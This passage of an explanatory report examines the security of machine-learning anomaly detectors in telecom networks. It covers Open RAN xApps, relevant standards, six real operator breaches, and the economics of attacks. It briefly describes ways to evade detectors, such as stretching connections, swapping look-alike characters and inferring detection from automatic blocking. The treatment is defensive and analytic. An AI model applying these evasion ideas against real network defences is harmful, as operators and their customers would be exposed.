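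Software can also fall short of the rules. In a 2025 master's thesis, *Attack Vector Evaluation and Adversary Simulation using xApps*, Dieterich tested the O-RAN Software Community's reference version of the fast controller. The thesis came out of a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Dieterich built and deployed malicious xApps and directed them with Caldera, a platform for simulating attackers. The thesis reports weaknesses in the supply and deployment of xApps, in access control and in the isolation between xApps.

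A commercial controller may be better protected than the reference software. Dieterich also excluded attacks on machine learning, so the thesis does not show that these xApps could have misled a detector. But an attack like the one on the jamming detector starts by running malicious code on the controller, and that step worked on the reference software.

Independent certification could expose such gaps, but it has only just begun. The Alliance's first security certificate, introduced in July 2026, covers radio units. The Alliance's 2026 plans also included test schemes for the distributed unit and the management system that contains the slow controller, but did not mention the fast controller or its xApps.

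### Which texts bind anyone

None of these specifications is law. Publication by ETSI gives the O-RAN requirements more standing but does not make them compulsory. An operator can make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a purchase contract, and a government could refer to them in its own rules.

The same is true of more general texts on AI security. ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in April 2025 as a 15-page technical specification and later developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. arc42's summary, *ETSI EN 304 223*, describes requirements for five phases of a system's life, including security training for each role, timely updates, and recovery plans for attacks specific to AI. The standard also calls for comprehensive logs of system and user actions. This may be the most useful requirement for a telecom detector, because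 without a record of the model's inputs an investigator can hardly tell manipulation from an ordinary mistake.

In the United States, a council that advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) but cannot make rules has reported on the security risks of 6G. According to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026), the council's report warns of manipulated algorithms, compromised suppliers and networks too complex for operators to detect threats in real time. Brian Daly of AT&T, who took part in the work, said the industry must deal with security before deploying 6G.

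| Text | Latest version or date | What it offers on machine learning | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN security requirements | 15.00, July 2026 | controls for models, training data and monitoring | binding only through contracts or other rules |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | 2025 | definitions of attacks, defences and their limits | voluntary guidance |
| ETSI standard on AI security | specification of April 2025, later EN 304 223 | security practices for the whole life of a system | voluntary standard |
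| FCC advisory council's 6G report | April 2026 | warnings for policymakers and companies | advice |

NIST's taxonomy is the most specific of the four texts about how attacks work, but it sets no requirements for operators to comply with. Only the O-RAN text is written for controllers and xApps.

Operators have legal duties whether or not they use machine learning. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the South Korean government fined SK Telecom and ordered security upgrades after a 2025 breach because the company had not adequately protected the data on subscribers' SIM cards.

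### How intruders got into telecom operators

A malware attack on SK Telecom led to the leak of 26.96 million user data records. The table compares this breach with five other incidents.

| Operator | Known route or cause | What the intruders reached |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile, US, 2024 | activity came from another operator's router | at least one system |
| SK Telecom, South Korea, 2025 | malware | 26.96 million records |
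| Four operators in Singapore, 2025 | unknown software flaw | critical systems, a little technical data |
| Odido, Netherlands, February 2026 | not disclosed | personal data of 6.2 million customers |
| Telus, Canada, 2026 | stolen credentials | personal data and billing records |
| CSCTelecom, Latvian branch, 2026 | flaw in one system | possibly 125 million text messages |

Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, broke into T-Mobile as part of a wider campaign. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. T-Mobile's staff searched their network for months without success. *T-Mobile перерізав кабель, що дало можливість вигнати китайських хакерів зі своєї мережі* (Сизов, 2026) reports that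 they then noticed unusual behaviour in one system, coming from a router that belonged to another telecom company. The security chief and three colleagues drove to the data centre and cut the system's cable with scissors.

In Singapore, a suspected Chinese espionage group known as UNC3886 broke into all four major operators. Computer Weekly's *Singapore mounts largest ever cyber operation to oust APT actor* (2026) reports that the group used a flaw unknown to the defenders to get past the firewalls, then installed rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Removing the group took 11 months and more than 100 people. According to AsiaOne's *4 telcos targeted in cyber attack by threat group*, the operators themselves raised the alarm in March 2025 after noticing suspicious activity. The authorities found no evidence that the group had taken customer records.

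The 2026 breaches in the table mostly exposed customers' data, and none of the published accounts mentions an attack on the radio network. TechRadar's *Major telco breach sees 6.2 million users have personal info leaked* (2026) traces the Odido theft to a customer contact system. Kovacs's *Telus Warns Customers of Account Breaches* (2026) reports that the intruders used stolen credentials over several months. CSCTelecom acknowledged and fixed a vulnerability, but Telecompaper's *CSCTelecom leak may affect 125 mln text messages from Latvian branch database* (2026) reports only that the messages may have leaked.

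Gajjar and colleagues cite the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said in 2025 that basic flaws such as default passwords cause a large proportion of telecom breaches. In the Singapore case, by contrast, UNC3886 used an unknown flaw and a rootkit, which takes great skill. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that it attacked a machine-learning model.

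### Whether a learned detector was there

The accounts of these six incidents do not state whether the operator was running a learned detector, so they can't show that one failed or helped. At T-Mobile and in Singapore, unusual activity exposed the intruders. An anomaly detector is designed to flag such activity, but an analyst reading logs could also have noticed it.

The Telus case is the closest to the problem Anderson described in 1980, in which someone works under a stolen identity. Suppose an employee normally opens 20 customer records a day. A detector should flag the account if it opens 500 in one night. But an intruder who knows nothing about the model could open 20 a day during working hours and collect 1,800 records in 90 days without exceeding the normal rate.

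Detectors that monitor radio KPIs or signalling would not have detected this intruder, because looking up customer records leaves no trace in that data. An operator could therefore fully secure its Open RAN detector and still suffer a breach like those at Odido and Telus.

The rootkits in Singapore are the nearest parallel to the tampering in the laboratory experiments. A rootkit can falsify what an infected machine reports about its own programs and connections, so any detector relying on those reports would have received false data, whether it used machine learning or fixed rules. Measurements from other machines, such as the traffic leaving the infected one, are harder to falsify.

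### How far silence is evidence

No public case shows an attacker deliberately manipulating an operator's learned detector. How much this silence proves depends on how likely such a manipulation would be to become public. Let s be the share of breaches that involve one, and q the chance that investigators discover it and someone publishes it. If the cases are independent, the probability that none of n breaches reveals a manipulation is

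P(silence) = (1 − s · q)<sup>n</sup>

If half of all breaches involved a manipulated detector and 90% of manipulations became public, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing no reported manipulation in six breaches. Seeing none would then be strong evidence that manipulation occurs in fewer than half of breaches. If only 10% of manipulations became public, the chance would be 74%, and seeing none would be almost no evidence.

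The second figure for q is probably closer to the truth. A successful evasion raises no alarm, and slow poisoning looks like drift. Investigators focus on how the intruders got in and what they took, and operators rarely publish details of their detectors. If an operator hasn't kept the model's inputs, nobody can check later whether someone altered them.

Attackers have also had few opportunities to carry out the attacks on xApps. In early 2025, the O-RAN Alliance surveyed its operator members and found that they were moving from evaluating the architecture to deploying it. The lack of known attacks on third-party xApps is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once many operators depend on them.

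### Simple methods and cheaper attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on adversarial machine learning has moved away from what attackers do. Their evidence includes the phishing pages mentioned earlier, which used cropped and blurred images. The telecom breaches fit this view, since an intruder with a valid password has little reason to build a surrogate model.

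But those phishing pages were still attempts to evade a learned detector. The study is evidence that attackers do this without elaborate optimisation. Some of the most effective manipulations in the telecom experiments were also simple, such as making a connection last a little longer or replacing a letter with a look-alike. An operator should test its detector against such changes before testing it against gradient-based attacks.

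AI tools could change which attacks are worthwhile by making familiar ones faster and cheaper to repeat, even if they produced no new kind of attack. Attackers who can make many more attempts could also change their disguises more often.

Attacks on detectors can become cheaper and still cost more than other attacks. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average for one success. Suppose guessing a password costs $1 per attempt and works once in 1,000 attempts, while disguising an attack from the detector costs $5,000 per attempt and works half the time. One success then costs an average of $1,000 with password guessing and $10,000 with the disguise. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, the costs fall to $100 and $1,000, and password guessing is still cheaper.

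The order changes if the operator removes weak passwords. If a guess works only once in 100,000 attempts, a success costs $10,000 even at the lower price, and the disguise becomes cheaper. These prices are invented, and a real intruder may need both a way in and a way to stay hidden. But the example shows how better basic security could lead attackers to target the detector, and why the current record of breaches is a poor guide to a network that has fixed its simpler weaknesses.

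Easy, repeated attempts also help an attacker more if the attacker can tell which ones worked. A customer outside the network usually can't, so even an AI agent that keeps trying may not know how to improve its disguise. Automatic blocking can reveal the result, because an attacker whose connection drops a tenth of a second after each failed attempt can infer that the attempt was detected. The attacker can't learn this from an alarm that only an analyst sees.
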